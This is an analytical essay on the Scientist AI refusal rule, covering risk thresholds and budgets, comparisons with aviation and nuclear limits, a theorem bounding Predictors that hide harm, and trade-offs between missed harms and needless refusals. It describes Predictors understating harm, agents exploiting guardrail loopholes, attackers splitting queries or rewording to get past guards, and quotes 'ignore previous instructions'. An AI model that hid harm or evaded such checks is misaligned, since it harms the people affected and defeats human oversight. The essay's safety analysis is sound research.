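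For any harm that starts below the floor, the rule becomes an absolute limit, and the layer withholds the answer once the probability of H reaches ε × e^α, here 2 in a million. A floor of 1 in a trillion would make the layer withhold all three answers. It would also make the layer withhold an answer that raised the probability of H from 1 in a trillion to 2 in a trillion, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. Operators who publish α but treat ε as a programming detail would therefore leave their policy on rare harms partly unexplained.

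### One answer and the whole deployment

The system-level threshold, A_safe, is the largest rise in the log-odds of H that the designers accept from deploying the system with its refusal rule, compared with a system that answers every query with "noprediction".

The policy layer applies α to the Predictor's own estimates before releasing an answer. Bengio and colleagues use A_safe only in their analysis, where a Predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded deployment exceeds A_safe under the exact Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute.

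Keeping every answer below α does not keep the total below A_safe. Suppose a collector asks which valley has a nest, then which cliff, then which ledge, and each answer raises the log-odds of theft by 0.49. The chance of theft rises from 1% to 1.6%, then 2.6%, then 4.2%. The layer releases all three answers because each raises the log-odds by less than 0.69, although together they raise the log-odds by 1.47. Giving the Predictor the collector's earlier questions does not solve this, because the baseline then includes the risk from the earlier answers and the rule subtracts it.

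With more answers, the totals become implausible. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases add together, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A harm with a starting probability of one in a million would then have a probability of 2.2%, and one that started at 1% would be almost certain.

The rises add in this way only if each answer multiplies the odds left by the previous one, as successive steps of a single plan might. Suppose instead that the 1,000 answers go to 1,000 unconnected people, and each answer creates a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of a theft. The first answer again raises the log-odds by 0.01. After all 1,000, the chance of theft is about 10.4%, a total log-odds rise of 2.4. Later answers add almost as much probability as the first, but to a higher baseline, so each raises the log-odds by less.

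The total rise in the probability of harm can also be larger than the sum of the rises estimated for each answer. The rule compares releasing one answer with withholding it while the layer treats all other queries as usual. Suppose ten members of a gang ask about the same valley, and any one answer is enough for a theft. If the Predictor predicts that the layer will answer the other nine, the chance of theft is 3% with or without the tenth answer, so the rise is zero. The same is true for each of the ten, so the layer answers them all, and together the answers raise the chance from 1% to 3%.

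Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, so they separately assume that the system would stay within A_safe if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. They say this condition must be checked or assumed for each H and each way of deploying the system.

### Spending a total budget

If operators know how the rises combine and how many answers the system will give, they can treat A_safe as a budget and divide it among the answers. Bengio and colleagues name several ways to do this and leave the details to future work. Each has a drawback, which we can illustrate with a budget of 0.69 and rises that add together.

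The simplest way is to give every answer a fixed share. For a million answers, the threshold α would be 0.00000069. The harmless answer about whether eagles ever nest on cliffs has a rise of 0.01, which is more than 14,000 times this threshold. Even if nearly all of the error that Potash measured cancelled in the subtraction, the remainder would put about half of all harmless answers over the threshold.

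Operators could instead keep a running budget and subtract each answer's rise from it as the layer releases the answer. Answers with no effect on H would use none of the budget, and operators would not need to guess the number of queries. But a collector could use up the budget with 69 questions like the one about cliffs, and ornithologists who asked later would get no answers. Errors would also reduce the budget if overestimates were subtracted and underestimates added nothing back. With a typical error of only 0.01 in each rise, about 170 harmless answers would use it up.

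Resetting the account for every conversation or every day prevents one user from blocking the others, but it also gives someone who collects answers over time a new allowance after each reset. A daily allowance of 0.01 adds up to 3.65 over a year, which multiplies the odds by about 38.

A fourth option is to lower α as the budget shrinks, for example by letting each answer use at most 1% of what is left. The system would never exceed the budget, but it would become steadily stricter. If 1,000 answers had each used their full allowance, the next could raise the log-odds by only 0.0000003.

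None of these schemes covers someone who collects information by asking several companies one question each. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to later work.

### Tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have been setting such limits for decades. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft regulators aim for less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. They based this objective on the accident record, in which serious accidents happened about once per million hours and system failures caused about a tenth of them. They assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could kill people, so each may occur at most once per billion hours, which is a widely used figure.

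This is the fixed-share method. It works for aircraft because engineers can list the ways an aircraft can fail, but nobody can list the questions people will ask a Scientist AI. The limit is also a rate per flight hour, so it does not cap the total number of accidents. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year at the limit has one such accident a year on average.

The US Federal Aviation Administration tolerates a lower probability of failure when the outcome would be more severe. Its advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) calls for designs in which major failures are "improbable" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". Operators of a Scientist AI could similarly define a series of harm events and set a lower α for the more severe ones, such as a lower α for the theft of twenty eggs than for the theft of one.

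Besides using probability, the circular says that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing, and that a safe design usually needs at least two of the principles it lists.

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a relative limit, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living near a plant already face from other accidents. On the log-odds scale, this is a rise of about 0.001, roughly 1/700 of the threshold in the egg-theft example. The limit has the same form as α, but its baseline is a public national accident statistic, whereas the baseline for α is another of the Predictor's estimates.

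In February 1988, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a document comparing nuclear risks with other risks. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into a proposed reactor, had recommended it. HSE started from the public's wish to know, and argued that people ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and of how companies control them.

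The 1992 edition defined three regions of risk, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* recounts. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Between them, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The top region begins at a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The bottom region lies below 1 in a million for both.

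HSE later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power and consulted on it. It received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable according to its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The scheme still has critics. Four risk consultants, including Stanley and Nicholls, titled their paper on it *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

The refusal rule has no middle region. With two thresholds, the layer could release answers below 0.01 and withhold those above 0.69. In between, it could look for an easy way to reduce the risk, such as naming the district but not the valley, or ask a person to decide. For risks in its middle region, HSE also weighs the cost of reducing them against the gain in safety, whereas the refusal rule doesn't account for how useful an answer is to the person who asked.

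Britain also put the HSE scheme to public consultation, and α has no such process. Bengio wants society to choose the threshold, but in the 2026 paper the designer fixes A_safe. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail would decide "based on our risk tolerances", without specifying whose. If LawZero alone picked the number, the public would not be consulted.

### A budget in an AI safety case

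A recent AI example sets its limit as an absolute probability. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a trial safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. The top claim is that the agent will cause such harm with a probability below 1 in 10,000 over three months.

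The team then split this budget:

- 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice
- 1 in 20,000 for harm without malice, made up of
  - 1 in 40,000 for mistakes
  - 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues goals of its own

The shares add up only if every possible harm belongs to exactly one branch. The team assigns a harm with several causes to the branch of its dominant cause, but notes that nobody has tested this rule on such cases, for example when a thief exploits an agent's mistake.

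The scheming branch divides again, into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's own systems. The team had not yet set each one's share of the 1 in 40,000, but the claim about the robots' code already uses all of it, leaving none for harm through the company's systems.

The three-month limit starts over with each renewal, so if RobotCorp renewed the case every quarter, the tolerated risk would be about 4 in 10,000 a year.

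Converting between RobotCorp's limit and A_safe requires a baseline probability of harm. Adding 1 in 10,000 to that probability raises the log-odds by 0.69 if the baseline is 1 in 10,000, but by 4.6 if it is 1 in a million.

Barrett and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 1 in 10,000 or assess how confident one can be in the number, and they list both omissions as weaknesses. They were testing a method on an invented company, so the figure is an example of how to divide a budget and has no authority as a standard.

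### When the estimates are poor

The case for stating a number is strongest when the alternative is a claim nobody can test. RobotCorp's safety case first borrowed the assumption that human oversight works as well on AI agents as on employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew it because no measurement could show it to be wrong. They replaced it with a quantity, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the checks catch before the code goes into use. They hadn't yet gathered the evidence, but an auditor would know what to ask for. Similarly, an operator who publishes α = 0.69 gives critics something more definite to dispute than a promise to withhold "dangerous" answers.

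A threshold can also work despite some kinds of error, as long as the Predictor correctly ranks answers by how much they raise the chance of harm. If it overstated every rise by a factor of three, operators could triple α and make exactly the same decisions, though α would no longer mean the doubling that people had agreed to. Errors that vary from question to question, as the inconsistencies in Potash's test did, would distort the ranking.

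Bengio and colleagues allow for estimation error with a safety margin. If people accept a rise of 0.69 in the log-odds of H and the estimate may be off by 0.4, operators should set the threshold α at 0.29. This works when H is fairly likely. But their accuracy argument limits only the error in the probability, and the same error can have a much larger effect on the log-odds when H is rare. Overestimating the probability by 1 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by 0.01 if the true chance is 1%, and by 4.6 if it is one in a million. For the rarer harm, the margin is larger than the whole tolerance, and the layer could release nothing.

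Small probabilities are also very hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For RobotCorp a trial is three months of use, so testing a single deployment directly would take about 7,500 years. Aviation engineers face the same difficulty, so they measure how often parts fail and use those rates to calculate the chance of larger failures. The Federal Aviation Administration's later *AC 25.1309-1B* has a section on justifying the assumptions and data behind such calculations. This method is harder to apply to a question that could help cause a catastrophe, because the question may come up only once, whereas parts fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate.

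A precise-looking threshold can also hide how much the decision depends on the inputs. If the threshold is strict and the estimates are uncertain, someone who wants to release an answer can leave α alone and argue for a slightly different estimate of how many askers are malicious, or for a broader H.

According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three British regions are meant to apply whether or not anyone can quantify a risk. Barrett and colleagues describe how the whole approach changes as uncertainty grows. People can assign probabilities and decide by them while they can list the possible futures, but once they can foresee only the next step, they have to explore and need to be able to recover from a wrong move. Recovery is hard here because operators cannot take back an answer after someone has read it.

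The precautionary principle is the obvious fallback. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues argue that it must apply when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, and they cite its use in risky biological research and geoengineering. They were writing about building superhuman AI, but the same reasoning would require the layer to withhold an answer whenever H is grave and the estimates are unreliable. Operators would still need another threshold for how unreliable the estimates must be before the layer withholds an answer.

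The 2026 paper suggests that another model could estimate the error in the calculated risk, and the threshold could adapt to that estimate. If the estimated rise in the probability of harm were 0.2 with a likely error of 0.1, the layer would release the answer. With a likely error of 0.6, the true rise could be 0.8, and the layer would withhold it. The error model would need to learn from past mistakes, and there are none for a harm that has never happened.

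## Does training produce predictors that hide harm?

The refusal rule works only if the Predictor does not hide harm. If the Predictor put the chance of egg theft at 1% whether or not the collector learns about the northern valley, the estimated increase in risk would be zero, and the policy layer would release the location at any threshold above zero. A safety margin allows for ordinary estimation errors, but not for a Predictor that understates harm whenever doing so would let a harmful plan go ahead.

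A Predictor that hides harm could arise by accident. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a network might acquire goals partway through training, even though neither the network with its random starting weights nor the Bayesian posterior it is trained to approximate has coherent goals. Theorem 5.26 of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of a harmful result at every step of training.

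### Dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the refusal rule, rather than never answering, raises the log-odds of H by more than the system-level threshold A_safe. They measure this increase with the exact posterior, because a Predictor that hides harm would estimate the increase from its own deployment as small.

Suppose A_safe is 1.5, and a ring of collectors questions the system for a year. The Predictor estimates that each answer adds nothing to the chance of egg theft, so the layer releases them all. According to the posterior, the answers together raise that chance from 1% to 40%, a log-odds rise of 4.19. That exceeds A_safe, so this Predictor is dangerous. Another Predictor might make just as many errors about rainfall without being dangerous, because those errors don't help anyone steal eggs.

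Under this definition, a Predictor is dangerous if its guarded deployments exceed A_safe, whether it has a hidden goal or a badly mistaken idea of how thieves behave.

### Comparing Predictors with the same loss

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used the board game Go to illustrate why he expects dangerous Predictors to be rare. If about one move in 100 is good at each turn, and a player must find about 100 good moves to win, a random player wins with a probability of about 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A Predictor that steers people towards a disaster they are trying to avoid must also get a long series of answers right, so such Predictors should make up a tiny fraction of possible Predictors.

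Rarity alone proves little, though. Networks that forecast well are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because each update tends to lower the loss, which measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore compare only Predictors with about the same loss. They divide the range of possible losses into narrow intervals of equal width, and the Predictors whose loss falls in one interval form a loss band.

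Two quantities describe what happens within the bands:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

According to the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell at every step of training. The table shows an invented example with three bands.

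| Loss band | Dangerous fraction before training | Share of training runs now in the band | Dangerous fraction among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 10% | 3 in a million |
| Middle | 2 in a million | 30% | 10 in a million |
| Low | 0.5 in a million | 60% | 1 in a million |

R_shell is 2 in a million, which comes from the middle band. Training has multiplied the dangerous fractions by 3, 5 and 2, so C_bad is 5 if no other step has a larger factor. The theorem's limit is therefore 5 × 2, or 10 in a million. The actual probability is 3.9 in a million, which is the average of the last column weighted by the third.

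The general proof follows the same steps. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of the dangerous fractions in the bands. Each fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value, and no starting value exceeds R_shell. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so this probability is at most C_bad × R_shell.

### Ten thousand wrong judgments

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a mental-health chatbot, whose replies the Predictor checks, to argue that R_shell is small. In their example, the chatbot can severely harm many users only by slowly making each one more vulnerable. If this takes 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, the Predictor must wrongly judge all 10,000 replies safe for the harm to occur. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰,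 or 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. R_shell is the fraction of Predictors that make every error in the set, and it could be much larger than independence would imply. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 has learned that affectionate replies never make anyone dependent, and all the harmful replies are affectionate. That one belief produces all 10,000 errors, so R_shell is at least 1 in 10,000.

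Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would make a Predictor dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it should contradict other things the Predictor has learned, such as the many accounts of people who became dependent on a flatterer, and the training objective penalises contradictions. This expectation is reasonable, but it is about how networks learn, and the figure of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ is not evidence for it.

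An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the independence calculation with a geometric one. In its simplest case, the Predictors in a band are spread evenly in every direction around the posterior. Suppose each Predictor answers a billion different queries, H depends on 10,000 of them, and a Predictor is dangerous if at least 1% of its total squared error falls on those 10,000. The average share is 0.001%, and the appendix's formula puts the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous below 10 to the power of minus 12 million.

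Real networks do not spread their errors evenly, because changing one weight alters many answers at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where a Predictor can vary a lot with little change in its loss.

A Predictor may be able to understate rare harms with little increase in its training loss. The proposal doesn't specify a formula for the loss, but a common choice is the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the posterior probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and the Predictor gives 1 in a million, its expected extra loss is about 0.006. If the posterior probability of rain is 60% and the Predictor gives 50%, the expected extra loss is about 0.020. Hiding 99.9% of the risk of a catastrophe therefore adds less than a third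 as much expected loss as the error in the rain forecast. A network could also make the catastrophe error thousands of times by applying one simple rule, that disasters don't happen.

Two features of the design work against this habit. The required minimum weight on harm questions raises the penalty, although Bengio and colleagues do not say what that weight should be. They also suggest starting the network with estimates near 50%, so that few Predictors understate harm at first. This starting point can lower R_shell, but it doesn't stop training from creating the habit later.

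### What training might favour

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Such training could favour the dangerous Predictors in a band only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the slope of the loss. Bengio and colleagues consider a strong correlation unlikely, since it would require thousands of specific errors to line up.

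Researchers have disputed similar reasoning about whether training produces AI systems that scheme. One argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well. The forum essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* concludes that such counting arguments provide essentially no evidence. The same objection applies to the 2026 paper, which counts possibilities to reach a reassuring conclusion.

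Training can favour a rare kind of network without any signal that singles it out. Of all the networks that could fit a set of training examples perfectly, nearly all would fail on new examples, yet training regularly produces ones that succeed. In that case the preference is helpful, and Bengio and colleagues' loss is supposed to cover new questions as well. But a preference for simple patterns could equally favour networks that systematically underestimate the probability of disaster. Bengio and colleagues allow for such preferences by using C_bad to measure their effect, so the objection counts against the claim that C_bad is small but leaves the theorem intact.

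### What the theorem takes for granted

Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once one accepts that a limit C_bad exists, but that is a very weak assumption. If the dangerous fraction of a band started at 1 in a trillion and training made every Predictor in the band dangerous, C_bad would be a trillion. The condition would still hold, but the theorem would show only that the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 100%.

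Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly, and the theorem gives no figure for either. LawZero's announcement of the paper (2026) described the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, which include small values of both quantities, and added that the argument was not an absolute guarantee. Lowering A_safe to be more careful may also weaken the guarantee, because more Predictors then count as dangerous and R_shell can rise.

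The posterior must also be safe when the refusal rule is applied, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call guardrail adequacy. The three answers about a valley, a cliff and a ledge, each below the trigger threshold, together raised the log-odds of theft by 1.47. If A_safe is 1, a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be dangerous, and so would nearly every Predictor close to it. R_shell would then be near 100%, making the bound useless, and further training would bring the Predictor closer to the dangerous posterior.

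A simpler result in another appendix doesn't use C_bad, so it applies even if C_bad is not small. If the Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation, and the posterior is adequate, the guarded system becomes safe in the limit. The result doesn't establish how much training is enough or what a Predictor might do before then.

### How to test the claim

The 2026 paper proposes an experiment that could refute a claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many networks with random starting weights, train some of them, and record which loss bands they fall into. Red teams, people who search for failures, would then look for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands, especially those where trained networks end up. If they found many dangerous Predictors in one band, the claim would be false.

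Even if no dangerous Predictor were found, the claim could still be false. If a thousand independently trained Predictors included no dangerous one, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of producing one is below about 0.3%, and training a large Predictor a thousand times would be too expensive for anyone. Low-loss bands are also hard to sample, because random starting weights almost never produce an accurate forecaster. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are.

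The testers would also have to recognise a dangerous Predictor, and the definition of "dangerous" depends on a posterior that nobody can compute. They could begin with worlds as small as the slot-machine simulation of 2024, where the exact posterior is available, though the behaviour of small networks might not carry over to large ones. For C_bad, the paper suggests checking whether signals that training responds to can predict which Predictors in a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If they can, training may be able to favour that set.

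### One wrong answer

The rarity argument is weaker for harms that require fewer errors. The table uses the same assumption that 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, independently of the other errors.

| Wrong judgments needed for the harm | Fraction of Predictors that make all of them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

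Even the last row is too optimistic if there are many chances to make the one error. If 1,000 malicious people ask different questions, and wrongly releasing an answer to any one of them is enough to cause the harm, 99.996% of Predictors will make at least one error. A large number of critical questions therefore makes dangerous Predictors common here, although it makes them rare when the harm needs coordination.

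The error doesn't have to be large either. For the one asker in a million who intends mass harm, the answer raised the log-odds by 1.61. An estimate of 0.6, which is off by about 1.0, would fall below the 0.69 threshold, and the layer would release the answer. For comparison, the seven models in Potash's test had average errors between 0.34 and 0.73 on single estimates.

Bengio and colleagues restrict the theorem to harms that need coordinated errors. They exclude deliberate misuse and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. If the layer wrongly releases one answer to a person who uses it to kill someone, the guarantee doesn't apply, even if R_shell and C_bad are as small as Bengio and colleagues hope.

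Fornasiere and colleagues likewise accept that people could misuse the system, and want access to it restricted and regulated. They are optimistic that a public version may need only two constraints on users. Users could submit only statements in the form reserved for facts, and could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD. Another instance of the system would block those queries, along with any whose answers it judged likely to cause significant harm.

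Someone could still ask about each step of the chemist's procedure as a plain fact, without mentioning a chemist. The system would then have to rely on its harm estimate for each query.

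## Missed harms and needless refusals

If the harm estimate for a query is too low, the policy layer may release a dangerous answer (a false negative). If the estimate is too high, the layer may withhold a harmless answer (an over-refusal).

A false negative is a released answer that an accurate estimate would have stopped. A theft does not by itself show that an estimate was wrong. With the trigger threshold at 0.69, the layer releases an answer that raises the log-odds of theft by 0.5, and a thief will occasionally use such an answer. The operators accepted the risk of such thefts when they set the threshold.

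### One threshold, two error rates

Suppose people ask the system a million questions, and 100 of them are dangerous. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every dangerous answer raises the log-odds of H by 1.86 and that harmless answers don't change it. The Predictor's estimates follow a bell curve around these true values, with a standard deviation of 0.4. All of these numbers are invented.

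With the threshold at 0.93, halfway between the two kinds of question, the check catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It misses 1 dangerous question and withholds 10,098 answers, of which 9,999 (99%) are harmless.

About 99% of the check's refusals are needless, even though it is right 99% of the time, because harmless questions are far more common than dangerous ones. Before the check, the odds that a question is dangerous are 1 to 9,999. A refusal raises those odds to only about 1 to 101, because the check is 99 times as likely to refuse a dangerous question as a harmless one. For half of the refusals to be justified, the check would have to flag only about one harmless question in 10,000 while still catching 99% of the dangerous ones.

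Operators can cut needless refusals tenfold by raising the threshold to 1.24. The check then flags about 0.1% of harmless questions but catches only 94% of dangerous ones.

| Threshold | Harmless answers withheld | Dangerous answers released | Share of withheld answers that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | about 100,000 | 0.04 on average | 99.9% |
| 0.93 | 9,999 | 1 | 99% |
| 1.24 | about 1,000 | 6 | 91% |

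Moving from the second row to the third gives about 9,000 more people a harmless answer but also releases 5 more dangerous answers. If each dangerous answer raises the chance of an egg theft from 1% to 6%, those 5 answers lead to an average of 0.25 more thefts. If H is an epidemic, operators may well prefer the first row.

Plotting the over-refusal rate against the miss rate at each threshold gives a detection error trade-off curve. (The better-known ROC curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught instead of the share missed.) At one end of the trade-off curve the layer withholds everything and misses nothing, and at the other it releases everything. Changing the threshold only moves the system along the curve.

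Lowering the rates of both missed harms and needless refusals requires a more accurate estimate of the probability of harm. If the standard deviation of the errors fell by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3, both rates would fall tenfold. The check with a threshold of 0.93 would then miss 0.1 dangerous questions on average and withhold about 970 harmless answers. Real errors probably include more extreme outliers than a bell curve does, so the real gains would be smaller.

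Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, measured points on two such curves. Their guard is a general-purpose language model with a written instruction to block or allow each input. In one test the dangerous inputs were prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text an AI system will read. For each permitted miss rate, they searched for the instruction that let through the most harmless inputs. The table gives their results with two OpenAI models as the guard.

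| Permitted miss rate | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless inputs passed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

The newer model did better on both missed harms and needless refusals at the strictest and laxest settings, but slightly worse on both at the 20% setting.

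No guard can avoid both missed harms and needless refusals under every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this for an idealised language model with no limit on the text it might write. A guard program that made neither error would be an algorithm for deciding which outputs the policy forbids, and for some policies no such algorithm exists. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will ever delete a file. A guard that blocks every program that would delete a file must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

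The theorem counts outputs and sets no minimum on the average error, so a guard could still make very few errors in ordinary use. It also doesn't strictly apply to a Scientist AI, because the Predictor's queries have a limited length. There are therefore finitely many queries, and a perfect list of the dangerous ones exists in principle, though nobody could write it.

### How dangerous answers get through

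Missing data cause some false negatives. Suppose the Predictor's data end before a shop starts selling a drone that can lift an egg from a ledge. The Predictor will rate a nest on an unclimbable ledge as safe. More computing power would not help, because the exact posterior would give the same rating. The operators can add the news to the context of the harm question if they have heard of it.

The Predictor can also be overconfident where the posterior is not. Bengio and colleagues call this a failure of "epistemic caution", for example when the Predictor gives a probability below 5% and the posterior is above 10%. They prove that the share of such failures among the queries people ask shrinks towards zero with more training, assuming the Predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all of those queries. They compare the remaining failures to well-established scientific theories that later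 fail in conditions nobody had tested.

A low overall failure rate gives weak protection when dangerous questions are rare. If a system fails on one question in 10,000, it fails on 100 in a million, and if only 100 of the million are dangerous, those could be the ones it fails on.

Misreading a question can also cause missed harms or needless refusals. Suppose a collector asks whether clutch 14 is complete. "Clutch" can mean the eggs in a nest or part of a car. The Predictor estimates the answer from the question alone, but it estimates the harm from a longer statement about what follows if this user receives this answer, so it may interpret the word correctly in one estimate and wrongly in the other.

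Suppose the harm estimate gives the egg reading a weight of only 5%, and under that reading, releasing the answer raises the chance of theft from 1% to 10%. Averaged over the readings, the chance rises only to 1.45%, a log-odds increase of 0.38, so the layer releases an accurate answer about eggs.

Users may try to cause such misreadings. Bengio and colleagues expect the way the design records text to give some protection. If a user writes "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a statement that somebody wrote those words, rather than an instruction to follow. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that this stops attacks on the training data or on the software that converts text into statements.

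Harm can also come from the combined answers to several harmless-looking questions, even when the estimate for each question is accurate. A running risk budget helps only if operators can tell which questions belong together, which is hard when someone splits a request across several accounts. Amer and colleagues do not analyze combinations of permitted outputs.

### When one Predictor answers and judges

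The Predictor both answers a question and estimates the harm of its answer, so one mistake can affect both. Sometimes this is harmless. For example, if the Predictor wrongly gives the northern valley a 0.05 chance of having a nest, it will underestimate the harm and the layer will release the number, but the number is useless to a collector.

Mistakes about how people would use a fact are more dangerous than mistakes about the fact itself. If the Predictor badly underestimates what collectors pay for eagle eggs, it can underestimate the harm of every answer about where eagles nest, even if all those answers are correct.

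A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one check misses 1% of dangerous questions. If a second check's errors were unrelated, only 0.01% would get past both. But if half of the first check's misses came from a mistake that both share, about 0.5% would get through. The 2025 plan uses a second instance to check answers. If that instance had the same weights as the first, it would share nearly all of the first one's mistakes, and even one trained afresh on the same data would share those caused by gaps in the data.

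An AI agent may also learn to exploit loopholes in its guardrail. Bengio listed this as an open problem in 2024 and now proposes to solve it by training the agent and guardrail together. He told 80,000 Hours that one network would choose the agent's actions, estimate their harm and estimate how reliable each harm estimate is, so that training does not reward the agent for exploiting unreliable estimates.

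Joint training addresses the way an agent finds loopholes. Suppose a separately trained agent considers 10,000 plans, and the guardrail wrongly passes 10 harmful ones. If harmful plans tend to earn more reward, the agent will probably choose one of those 10, even though they are only 0.1% of the plans. Joint training is meant to remove the reward for choosing them.

Reliability estimates help only where the network detects that its harm estimate is unreliable. In the drone example, nothing in the data suggests a problem, so the network would estimate a low probability of harm with high confidence. Bengio told the interviewer that the guarantee does not formally need the reliability estimates, because it rests on the rarity of networks that achieve difficult harmful goals. That argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, but not harm from a single wrong estimate about a ledge.

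Joint training also makes shared mistakes more likely, since both jobs depend on the same weights. In the same interview, Bengio agreed with the host that an independent judge is better than a model monitoring itself. They were discussing models that might deceive their overseers. An honest network would remove that concern, but it could still make the same mistake in both jobs.

Developers can't train the people who ask questions, and Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because an attacker can always find a way past an imperfect guardrail. Even simple repetition helps an attacker. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 rewordings would get through 63% of the time.

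Jawad and colleagues gave attackers up to 100 tries per attack, with GPT-4o mini as the guard. When the guard's instruction came from one ordinary optimisation method, 80% of attacks got through within 40 tries. When it came from another such method, 80% got through within 100. With the instruction they had selected for a miss rate of at most 10%, no more than 7% got through in 100 tries, but the guard also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

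### Where needless refusals come from

Safety margins are an obvious source of needless refusals. Allowing for an estimation error of 0.4 means lowering the threshold from 0.69 to 0.29. Among the million questions, this increases the number of harmless answers withheld from about 42,000 to about 234,000 and prevents the release of 0.17 dangerous answers on average. Upper bounds on harm can be even more cautious, as in the 2024 simulation, where the safest settings rejected nearly everything.

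A broad reading of H also leads to needless refusals. The operators wrote "destroys eggs", and the Predictor assigned a 20% probability to a reading that includes scaring the parents away, so the layer refused the photographer. If the operators meant only smashing, which the Predictor rated 80% likely, the refusal was needless.

Uncertainty about the asker produces refusals even when every estimate is accurate. In the northern valley example, 4% of askers were collectors who could not find the nest without the system. The layer withholds the answer from everyone, although this prevents no theft by the other 96%. If an asker proves that she is an ornithologist, and this cuts the probability that she is a collector a hundredfold, the answer raises the log-odds of theft by only 0.04 and the layer can release it.

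Some users may also be refused more often than others. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on training guard models, warns that over-blocking may unfairly affect people whose language or context differs from the training data. Jawad and colleagues note that an overall rate can hide this. If a system refuses 0.5% of harmless questions from 95% of users and 10.5% of those from the other 5%, its overall refusal rate is still 1%. The Scientist AI could have the same problem, because it is designed to abstain when it is very uncertain, and it will probably be less certain about languages that are rare in its data.

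Withholding harmless answers can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues point out that an over-cautious guard may withhold a warning, a remedy, or information showing that its own policy is defective. A count of missed harms does not include these losses.

### Choosing a threshold with a stated error rate

Researchers have developed ways to choose a threshold so that an error rate stays below a stated limit. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the designer limits the share of its answers that may be wrong. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with a 5% limit. The method tries many thresholds on questions with known answers, then keeps the one that lets the system answer the most questions within the limit.

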